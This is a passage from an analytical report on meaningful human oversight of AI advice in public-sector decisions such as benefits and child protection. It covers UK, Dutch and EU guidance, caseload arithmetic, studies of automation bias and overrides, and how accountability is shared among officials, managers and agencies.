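The draft criteria do not mention time or workload. An official who has two minutes for a case cannot review it properly, so a court could find that her review had no actual impact. But an agency could tick off every criterion without asking how many cases its officials handle in a day. The last criterion is also too narrow if agencies read it literally, because the data used for a decision may leave out the fact that would have changed it.

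Organisations' own accounts of their oversight are hard to interpret. In the draft impact assessment for the guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" and infers that humans keep some part in them. That inference is weak because organisations choose their own labels, and "some part" may fall well short of meaningful involvement.

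The final guidance appears not to have been published by mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had indicated that the final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the new regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Until the guidance or the code appears, agencies have to work from criteria that the regulator may still change.

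### Dutch and EU guidance

The Dutch data protection authority published its guidance in July 2025, after consulting government agencies, companies, academics and others. It gives organisations examples and questions to work through, grouped under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), mentions that time pressure and an unclear system can affect the outcome, working conditions that the British draft leaves out. The Dutch government's summary, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), emphasises that human intervention must serve a practical purpose.

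The guidance deliberately leaves open what counts as a decision and when its effect is significant. After the SCHUFA judgment, an earlier score may itself count as a decision, so an agency could do everything the guidance suggests for the official who signs the refusal and still come under Article 22.

The EDPS paper of September 2025 focuses on whether oversight works and offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful if a person is actively involved in a way that improves decisions, and effective if that involvement tangibly improves outcomes, such as by preventing harm. It adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues (2024): the official needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the freedom to act on her own judgement, and "fitting intentions".

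The condition about intentions, that the official is actually trying to protect people from harm, has no counterpart in the ICO's list. The EDPS illustrates it with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and in theory could have stopped wrong ones, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued. This suggests that agencies should look at their targets before they question the attitudes of their staff.

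The paper also suggests ways to test officials' attention. Airport screening systems sometimes insert a fictitious threat into an X-ray image and show the operator afterwards whether she caught it. A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims that carry a wrong recommendation. If officials caught only 12 of 50 errors, the agency would have direct evidence that it could not rely on their review, despite any assurances in its policy. The agency would have to allow time for the test cases and make sure no real claimant waited longer because of them.

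The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the supplier and the agency. Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

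Human involvement has a different legal effect under the AI Act than under the British and Dutch guidance. An agency that meets the GDPR standard avoids Article 22, but a high-risk system stays high-risk under the AI Act however good its officials are. Article 14 of the AI Act is also mainly about what people are able to do. A supervisor who monitors a system and can stop it might satisfy the article without considering every claim, whereas the ICO's draft expects someone to consider each one. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case, although a court could read "support" in Article 26 as including time.

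### Eleven minutes a case

Suppose an official has to finish 40 cases in a 7.5-hour working day, and each file takes 20 minutes to read. Without breaks, she has just over 11 minutes per case, so she cannot check every recommendation independently, even if policy requires it.

She might read 16 files properly and spend five minutes on each of the other 24, which adds up to 440 minutes. She would probably choose the 16 where the recommendation looked odd, so mistakes that looked normal, such as a plausible income figure that belonged to another person, would tend to be among the other 24.

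If deciding and recording the outcome take five minutes on top of reading, a full review takes 25 minutes and the official can complete 18 cases a day. The agency would need more than twice as many officials to keep up the old pace. Managers may answer that the software saves reading time by taking her straight to the relevant pages. If that cuts reading to ten minutes, she can complete 30 cases a day, but she is then checking only the pages that the software selected.

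Automating the easy cases can make an existing target impossible. In this invented example, an agency handles 10,000 claims:

| | Claims | Minutes to review each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy claims | 7,000 | 7 | 49,000 |
| Hard claims | 3,000 | 20 | 60,000 |
| All claims | 10,000 | 10.9 on average | 109,000 |

When officials handled every case, each could just about review 40 a day. Once software approves the easy claims, each remaining case takes 20 minutes, so an official can review only 22 a day. If managers keep the target at 40 because it worked last year, officials have to skip about half of the review. If managers use AI to justify a higher target, officials will have even less time for each case.

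No single minimum time would suit every case. An official can confirm an undisputed date of birth in a minute, but may need an hour to decide whether two people live as a couple. The EDPS likewise says that the time needed depends on the kind of judgement. An agency can measure the time by having several officials decide a sample of real cases without any recommendation, and then set caseloads for each case type. It should also set the target as a daily total, so that officials are not penalised for spending an hour on a case that needs it.

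Computer logs can then show where the condition fails. If officials need 20 minutes to read a typical file but confirm most refusals within four minutes, they are not reading the files. Longer times would not prove that they had read them, since a file can stay open on the screen while the official is away.

### The cost of disagreeing

An official with enough time may still avoid disagreeing with the system if disagreement brings extra work and scrutiny. The Dutch system Avola may create this problem. It applies benefits law as fixed rules and advises caseworkers whether an applicant qualifies for social assistance. Rotterdam states in the national Algorithm Register, under *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, that a professional always decides and may depart from Avola's advice. The Leiden region's entry, *Assess assistance application*, adds that an employee always checks the advice.

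Both entries say that any wrong advice comes from incorrect information, because the calculation rules are systematically checked. This gives caseworkers a reason to trust the output, although fixed rules are only as reliable as the records they use. The entries acknowledge that wrong advice could mislead an employee into refusing a benefit to someone who depends on it.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola in an unnamed Dutch municipality, working with eight people from the municipality, its ombudsman and civil society organisations. One participant pointed out that the municipality's public register stressed the caseworker's final say but could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decided. The researchers suggest that caseworkers may be under time pressure not to disagree with Avola, and may have to justify disagreeing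 in a written report, which quality assurance staff then check. They mention no such report or check for caseworkers who agree.

This is weak evidence of what happens in that municipality, since the researchers introduce the point with "perhaps" and none of the eight participants was a caseworker. But the incentive to follow the advice is clear. If each report takes 15 minutes, an official who departs from the advice four times spends an hour she was supposed to use to finish five other cases. She also risks a reprimand if a checker disagrees with her. She risks much less by agreeing with the advice, even if it is wrong, because nobody checks those decisions.

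Such an arrangement can also make the system look more accurate than it is. When the municipality assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights, it had to state which error measures it used, and it answered that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If caseworkers rarely record disagreements because disagreeing is burdensome, the agency will have few recorded errors and may take that as proof that the advice is nearly always right.

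There are good arguments for making officials explain why they depart from a system's recommendation. Officials can be mistaken or prejudiced, and one who waives a rule for people she likes is unfair to everyone else. A written reason lets a colleague catch the mistake or bias. It can also show developers that a rule is wrong or a data source is out of date. And if the system is right 99 times in 100, most careless departures will make the outcome worse.

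Wrongly agreeing with a recommendation harms a claimant just as much as wrongly departing from it, but a check on departures will never find it. In the earlier example of 200 proposed refusals, 20 were mistaken and officials departed from only four. A quality team that read only the departures would miss at least 16 wrongful refusals. If it also read a random 40 of the 196 refusals where officials agreed, it could expect to find about three of these mistakes, enough to show that something was wrong.

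The main objection to requiring an official to explain why she agrees with a recommendation is the work involved. At three minutes each, 40 explanations would take two hours of her day. She would soon paste in a standard sentence or ask a language model to write one, and the agency would have records of reviews that never took place.

An agency can avoid most of that extra work by requiring reasons for every adverse decision, whether or not the official followed the advice, but not for full approvals. If eight of the 40 cases are adverse, the explanations take 24 minutes. The official would name the fact that decided the case and the document that proves it. She could still copy both from the software's advice, so quality staff would need to compare some of her answers with the files. They should check cases where she followed the advice as well as cases where she didn't, and treat a wrongful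 refusal as equally serious whether or not the software had recommended it.

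## What officials do with AI advice

An official who has the authority, time and training to correct an AI system may still follow it when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right. Studies of caseworkers, civil servants, judges and child protection workers have found sharply different results. Social workers in one American county made better choices about which children to investigate when they could see a risk score, but most judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

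Automation bias can lead officials to follow wrong AI advice, but they can also override correct advice. In selective adherence, they follow advice more readily when it matches their existing beliefs or stereotypes. For example, an official may accept a mistaken fraud warning about a foreign claimant but question the same warning about a Dutch one.

### How a careful reviewer can make results worse

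Suppose a system recommends whether to pay each of 1,000 claims, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. An official overrides 60 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 correct ones. As a result, 130 claims have the wrong outcome (40 mistakes she missed and 90 she made), compared with 100 if she had accepted every recommendation, even though she caught most of the system's mistakes and rejected only a tenth of its correct advice.

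Her overrides are right 40% of the time, much better than the 10% she would get by overriding claims at random. But overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right.

This count treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, overriding proposed refusals is worthwhile when more than one in four of those overrides is right. The same official could then be doing a good job if most of her overrides turn refusals into payments.

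A good overall record can also hide selective adherence. Suppose the 100 mistakes are all wrongful refusals, half for people with Dutch names and half for people with foreign names. An official who catches 40 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second has caught 60%, the same as a colleague who catches 30 in each.

### Caseworkers and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how right and wrong answers from a chatbot affect caseworkers. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions on common errors in SNAP cases, and two quality control experts confirmed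 each answer.

A control group of 31 caseworkers worked without help and got 49% of the questions right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers set these suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45. On average, caseworkers with suggestions got 70% right.

The average conceals large losses when a suggestion was wrong. The figures below cover the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, and give the share of answers that were correct:

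| Questions | Correct suggestion | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 85% | 75% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 79% | 54% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 68% | 22% | 13% |
| All 35 | 73% | 38% | 19% |

Automation bias showed most clearly on the easy questions. Three in four caseworkers answered them correctly on their own, but fewer than one in three did when the chatbot suggested a wrong answer. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

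Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "underreliance plateau". Caseworkers got 73% of all questions right with chatbots that were 80 to 93% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were 96 to 100% accurate, so their accuracy improved much less than the chatbots' did.

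Both mistakes probably happened because caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their judgments of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one.

How accurate a chatbot must be to help therefore depends on how hard the question is. On easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one subtracted 45, so a chatbot would have to be right about 81% of the time before it helped. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one subtracted 9, so 17% would be enough. This assumes that caseworkers respond the same way to good and bad chatbots, which fits what the study found.

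The researchers modelled the experiment on a working chatbot made by the company Nava. The chatbot answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. If it made mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions, it would barely help with the easy ones. An agency could show suggestions only for hard questions, but it would first have to know which ones its staff find hard. The study's experts labelled the questions by difficulty in advance, but only 61% of those they considered easy were easy for the control group.

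These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. Government eligibility workers have more training in SNAP and cover fewer programmes, so they might be better at resisting wrong suggestions. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google or other tools. A caseworker at work can look up the rule, but she may have less time and more interruptions.

The suggestions did not save time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) modelled the queues at Missouri's SNAP call centres and suggested that AI could shorten the time staff spend on each caller. That may be true of a whole call, but staff still have to read and judge any answers a tool offers.

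In a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use it less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Chen, Esposito and colleagues say in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, published by Nava, that such tools help newer staff in particular. But the experiment found only a weak link between years of experience and accuracy, so an agency should be cautious about giving the tool to beginners because of that claim.

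### Advice that matches a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers defined automation bias as participants following the algorithm's prediction more than others followed the expert's. In the second and third experiments, they also varied the ethnic background of the person the decision concerned.

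| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No evidence | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No evidence | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

The lack of automation bias here is consistent with the chatbot experiment. Gosciak and colleagues compared a wrong suggestion with no suggestion, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a doubtful algorithm with an equally doubtful expert. Someone who trusts algorithms and experts equally, but too much, would show no automation bias in the Dutch test but would still make the wrong decision. An agency that replaced its algorithm with advice from a senior colleague might have the same problem.

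Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse, because a seemingly neutral score can give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. In the second study, participants favoured advice that matched a stereotype, but this effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

The result for civil servants is the most relevant to public agencies and the hardest to interpret. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. But the third study differed from the second in both participants and timing, so civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence in general, or the scandal may have changed their behaviour temporarily. They may also have answered the survey more carefully than they would handle a claim when tired at work.

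If the scandal explains the result, the effect could fade as new staff arrive. An agency can look for the effect in its own cases by comparing how often officials followed a sample of wrong recommendations for different groups of claimants.

### Judges who override a risk score

In American bail hearings, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Some courts give judges an algorithm's recommendation, which they can override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether these overrides improve decisions. Its data come from a US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

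Accuracy is hard to measure because when a judge detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns how he would have behaved on release. The researchers developed quasi-experimental methods to estimate accuracy despite these missing outcomes. Benefit agencies have a similar problem because they rarely discover that they wrongly refused a claimant unless she appeals.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A judge who overreacts might, for example, detain the next few defendants after reading about a man who attacked someone after being released.

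This is strong evidence against assuming that an override corrects a mistake. It does not show that the algorithm made judges' decisions worse, because the 90% figure compares their overrides with the algorithm, not with decisions made without it. Judges may also have lawful reasons to depart from a prediction. If a judge released a defendant because he had to care for a sick parent, and he then missed a hearing, a measure of accuracy would count the release as an error.

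An agency might want to identify officials who override the system well and give them the difficult cases. It would have to check about 200 of an official's overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time from someone whose overrides are right half the time. An official who overrides the system once a week would take about four years to make that many.

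A recommendation can also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges risking less blame for a release that turns out badly if the algorithm recommended it. If so, a judge may follow a recommendation without believing it is accurate.

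Public pressure also seems to make officials follow algorithmic advice more often without making them better at using it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

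### The child protection trial

The best evidence that officials and an algorithm can work well together comes from a randomised trial that Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to child protective services.

A team of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator to the family. They investigated about 30% of reports. A visit can protect a child, but it can also distress a family that has done nothing wrong. The agency also did not have enough staff to visit every family.

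The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The estimated chance of removal was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Developers had trained the model on about 500,000 earlier records. When comparing a child who was later removed with one who was not, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time.

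The model relied mainly on the household's history with child protection. It did not use race, ethnicity, disability or any details of the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if a teacher had just reported serious abuse. The tool made no recommendation about whether to investigate.

Grimon and Mills randomised households, and children kept their original group if someone reported them again. Teams could look up the score for families in the treatment group after hearing the allegation, but the screen showed no score for control families. Using the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Investigators who later visited the family did not have access to the tool.

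The researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records. Injury admissions were 21% lower in the tool group than in the control group, at about 13 per 100 children compared with about 17. This difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time.

The main result, on harm to children, is stronger. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The share of children with extremely high harm also fell, from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

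The findings warrant caution, partly because the researchers specified the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, and had not originally planned the analysis of extreme cases. None of the six outcomes was significant by itself at the 5% level in the full sample. The researchers also found no clear change in new reports or in removals to foster care, although the trial was too small to detect most plausible effects on removals. But the results for harm held up reasonably well when they built the index in other ways.

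Teams investigated about as many families with the tool as without it, and no more children with high scores, but they chose different children among those with the same score. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen the score. When teams had the tool, investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

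The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. With the tool, workers wrote more often about who had custody of the child, about siblings and about recent changes in the family. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes included something unknown or unclear. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. This evidence is only suggestive, because the notes record only part of each discussion.

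Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than others, even at similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was about 43 percentage points in the main analysis, and it fell to about 2 points when teams could see the score. These findings are fragile because only 170 of the children were recorded as Black.

The smallest group in that comparison had only about 23 children. The reduction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added hospital records of race, or when they used the analysis they had registered before the trial. They found no clear increase in harm to low-scoring Black children, but they had too few cases to rule one out.

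The tool also seemed to reduce gaps in later harm for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children. These reductions were large but could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills reported a highly significant result in earlier versions of the paper but have since traced it to a software error.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm choose by itself, because the law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the score. They estimated the result from the control group instead. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams did. This produced four groups:

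| | Team investigated | Team did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm would investigate** | Use the child's actual outcome | Reduce the child's actual harm by an assumed benefit |
| **Algorithm would not investigate** | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the bottom left favours the algorithm, because some of those children probably benefited from the visit. The size of the benefit in the top right is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values.

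Teams with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, or about equally well when the benefit of an investigation was very large. The difference was not statistically significant. Because the estimate favours the algorithm, matching it is still a good result for the workers. But this comparison is weaker evidence than a trial with an algorithm-only group would have been, and it does not justify the paper's confident statement that the combination outperformed both workers and algorithm.

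The researchers also asked whether the agency should have required an investigation of every child with a very high score. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the difference was only 0.1. Workers who could see the score had already identified most of the children a compulsory rule would have aimed to protect.

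An algorithm acting alone would also have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it. The researchers found no larger reduction in harm that would justify the extra investigations.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. Suppose officials working alone are right in 70% of cases, the system alone in 85%, and the two together in 80%. The officials are then 10 points more accurate with the system than without it, but 5 points less accurate than the system alone. An agency that measures only one of these effects will draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

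The Colorado teams nevertheless did at least about as well as the algorithm was estimated to do alone, while most judges did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it. Several conditions could explain this difference, but most of the evidence for them comes from comparing studies that also differ in many other ways.

**Information the system lacks.** The Colorado workers knew what the caller had just reported, and the model lacked that information, so they could add something even when its score was accurate. The judges who beat their algorithm also seemed to use information it did not have. In the chatbot experiment, by contrast, caseworkers judging suggestions on hard questions mostly did not know the answers themselves.

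No study here varied how much extra information officials had, so this condition is an inference, though a plausible one. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving some information out of a model might help people work with it. An agency should test this idea before deliberately building a less accurate system.

Knowing what goes into a score may help workers even when they are not told why a particular child scored high or low. Colorado's workers received no such explanations, but they learned from examples before the trial that the score summarised a family's history. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that it did not cover every kind of risk. A worker who knows that the score ignores a new allegation also knows that a low score is no reason to dismiss that allegation.

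This too is an inference, because the whole treatment group had the same training. Grimon and Mills cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues suggesting that people and AI work better together when people know more about a task and are aware of what they know better. Gosciak and colleagues propose that chatbots show their overall accuracy or the exact policy text behind each answer. They are now studying whether citing the policy text makes caseworkers more accurate. Earlier research found that citations increase trust, which would help when a suggestion is correct but could do harm when it is wrong.

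**Discussing cases in a group.** The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously, so a worker who wanted to ignore or rely on a score had to convince her colleagues. Bail judges normally decide alone, as did the caseworkers in the chatbot experiment. The benefits in the Colorado trial looked larger in bigger teams, but the difference could be due to chance, and the trial did not randomize team size. Because no one in the trial decided alone, it cannot show how much working in a group contributed.

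Groups also take more staff time. The teams spent about 20 minutes on each report, or roughly 100 minutes in total for five workers. An official who handles 40 benefit cases a day has about 11 minutes for each, so an agency that buys her a similar tool should not expect the Colorado results. It could reserve group discussion for a few difficult refusals and test whether that catches more mistakes.

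The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data, a different task from casework. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also let more mistakes through, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about those people may explain the difference.

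Labelling data has no consequences for a claimant, so an official might try harder when a family could lose its income. She might also try less hard if disagreeing with the AI means writing a report that a manager will check. Albright's study of judges suggests that blame can matter as well as effort. In Colorado, workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the tool, and it proposed no outcome for them to overrule.

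The effort it takes to correct a recommendation would be easier for an agency to test than the other conditions. The agency could randomly assign officials to two versions of the same screen. Officials using the first would give a written reason only when they depart from a recommendation, while those using the second would give one for every refusal, including refusals the system recommended. Independent reviewers would then check a sample from each group for wrong recommendations that officials followed and correct ones that they overrode.

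## Who answers for a decision that AI advised on

In an invented case, a woman claims a means-tested benefit. The AI system finds £18,000 in a bank account, which is above the savings limit, and recommends refusing the claim. An official agrees and signs the refusal letter. The account belongs to someone else with the same name and date of birth, and the claimant goes seven weeks without money before the agency corrects the mistake.

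The official signed the refusal, but she did not write the matching rule, set her own caseload or buy the software. Whom the agency holds accountable also affects later cases. Albright's study of bail judges suggests that people who expect less blame for following a recommendation follow it more often.

### What it means to answer for something

The definition of accountability used here comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). It describes a relationship in which an actor, such as an official or an agency, owes an explanation to a forum, such as a tribunal, an auditor, a parliament or a manager, and may face consequences. These can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but a critical report can lead parliament to put pressure on a minister.

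For Bovens, accountability differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of consequences. An agency that publishes a description of its software is being transparent, which helps a forum ask good questions, but publication doesn't oblige anyone to answer them.

Accountability also differs from causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. To be accountable, the official has to give an explanation to someone entitled to judge it, and that person may decide she is not to blame at all. A clerk who mistyped a date of birth years ago may have helped cause the wrong refusal, even if the slip was an ordinary one. Blame is a judgement that someone behaved badly, and a newspaper can blame an official who never gets to explain herself. Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, and the agency may have to pay the seven weeks' benefit even if nobody was careless.

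Officials and agencies usually answer to several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A tribunal considers whether the claimant was entitled, while an auditor may ask what an error cost. An official whose manager mostly asks how many cases she closed will probably pay more attention to the manager than to a tribunal that sees few of her decisions.

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies this definition to AI that advises officials. A forum has to examine both how the system arrived at its output and what part that output played in the human decision. In the invented case, the forum needs explanations of why the software matched the two women and why the official accepted the match. Software cannot be the actor, so responsibility stays with the people who supply, adopt and use it.

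### Many hands

It is often hard to identify who should answer for a decision in a large organisation, because many people contribute to it and some leave before the results are known. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The wrong refusal depended on a supplier whose software matched people by name and date of birth, a senior civil servant who approved the software, a manager who set a fast pace and an official who did not open the bank record. Each can truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the others.

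Bovens sets out four strategies that a forum can use:

- **Corporate:** it holds the organisation to account as a single body.
- **Hierarchical:** it starts with the person at the top, who answers for everyone below and can then question them internally.
- **Collective:** it holds any member of the organisation responsible for the whole.
- **Individual:** it judges each person by what he or she contributed.

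The corporate strategy suits the claimant best, because she needs her money and should not have to find out which database gave whom the wrong information. But taxpayers bear the cost, and the people who designed the process may carry on as before. The hierarchical strategy gives parliament someone to question, although a minister will rarely know anything about a single bank record. Bovens finds collective accountability hard to justify except in small bodies such as cabinets, because it treats a junior clerk the same as the director who gave the order.

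He considers the individual strategy the fairest way to impose sanctions. It also takes the most work, because someone has to reconstruct what each person did, so an investigator with little time will start with the official named on the letter.

### Why the nearest human gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operators of automated systems systematically absorb the blame for failures, even if they had little control over them, and so protect the reputation of the technology. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

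One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the gauge they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter where the accident began. Newspapers nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to human error.

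Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a recoverable stall. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced this aircraft's. The two less experienced pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automation instead of flying by hand. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

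Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. She concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident.

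A few selected accidents cannot show how often this happens, and Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Errors in benefit decisions also tend to emerge slowly, as the Therac-25 overdoses did, so investigators may have time to look beyond the official. But British local government shows signs of the mismatch she describes. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees spoke of a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act.

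### Following a wrong recommendation, and overriding a right one

In the £18,000 case, the official's responsibility depends on facts that can't be learned from her signature. Suppose she had 11 minutes and saw only a summary, in which nothing looked odd. Then she contributed to the refusal but could hardly have prevented it. If her manager reprimands her and the matching rule stays in place, she is a crumple zone in Elish's sense, and the next official will make the same mistake.

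Now suppose the claimant had written, "That account isn't mine", and the official saw the message, had half an hour to check it and didn't. The official controlled that step and should answer for it. The people who allowed matching by name and date of birth should still answer for the rule, since her carelessness did not make it any safer.

An official who overrides a correct recommendation should be able to explain why, because the override was her own act. But a forum should judge her on what she knew and did at the time. Suppose the account really is the claimant's, but the claimant says it belongs to her sister and sends a convincing letter from the bank, so the official overrides the recommendation and pays. Six months later the agency discovers that the letter was forged. If the official followed the normal procedure for checking letters, she made a reasonable decision that turned out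 badly. She would have no such defence if she had waived the check because she liked the claimant.

Here too, other people may share responsibility. If the agency never told her that this kind of match is right 99 times in 100, she had no way to know how strong the evidence against the claimant was.

Agencies can easily treat wrongly following a recommendation differently from wrongly overriding one, because an override leaves a record that prompts a check and agreement often doesn't. Suppose an official thinks a recommended refusal has probability p of being wrong. She expects trouble F if she wrongly follows it and trouble O if she wrongly overrides it. Overriding is safer for her only if pF is greater than (1 − p)O, which means that p must exceed O/(O + F).

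Suppose a system recommends refusing a claim, and the official deciding it would face four times as much trouble for wrongly overriding the system as for wrongly following it. She will protect herself by refusing the claim unless she is more than 80% sure that the system is wrong. But if a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, she ought to override the system whenever the probability that it is wrong is above 25%. When that probability is between 25% and 80%, her interest conflicts with the claimant's. An agency that wants honest judgements has to make the trouble officials face for each kind of mistake better match the harm it does.

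### What each person can fairly answer for

A workable rule is that people answer for what they controlled, including warnings they could have passed on.

An official controls how carefully she reads, whether she phones the claimant, what she records and whether she reports a recurring fault. She cannot answer for a fact that the screen did not show her, or for having to read 40 files in a day when she has time for only 18.

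Her **manager** sets the caseload, decides which decisions to check and can make it easy or hard for staff to disagree with the AI's recommendations. If his superiors gave him an impossible target, he should answer for whether he told them that staff were leaving files unread.

The **senior owner** is the senior civil servant who approved the system's purpose, data, threshold and launch, and can switch it off. This person should answer for patterns that no official could see, such as 20 wrong proposals in every 200. Many agencies have no such person, because one unit buys the software, another runs the data and a third uses the result. Naming an owner is probably the simplest remedy for the problem of many hands, provided the owner can stop the system in practice.

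The agency head and the minister decide on the budget, the staffing, the legal basis and how much money the system has to save. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a wrong refusal without deserving blame for it, unless the minister ignored a warning.

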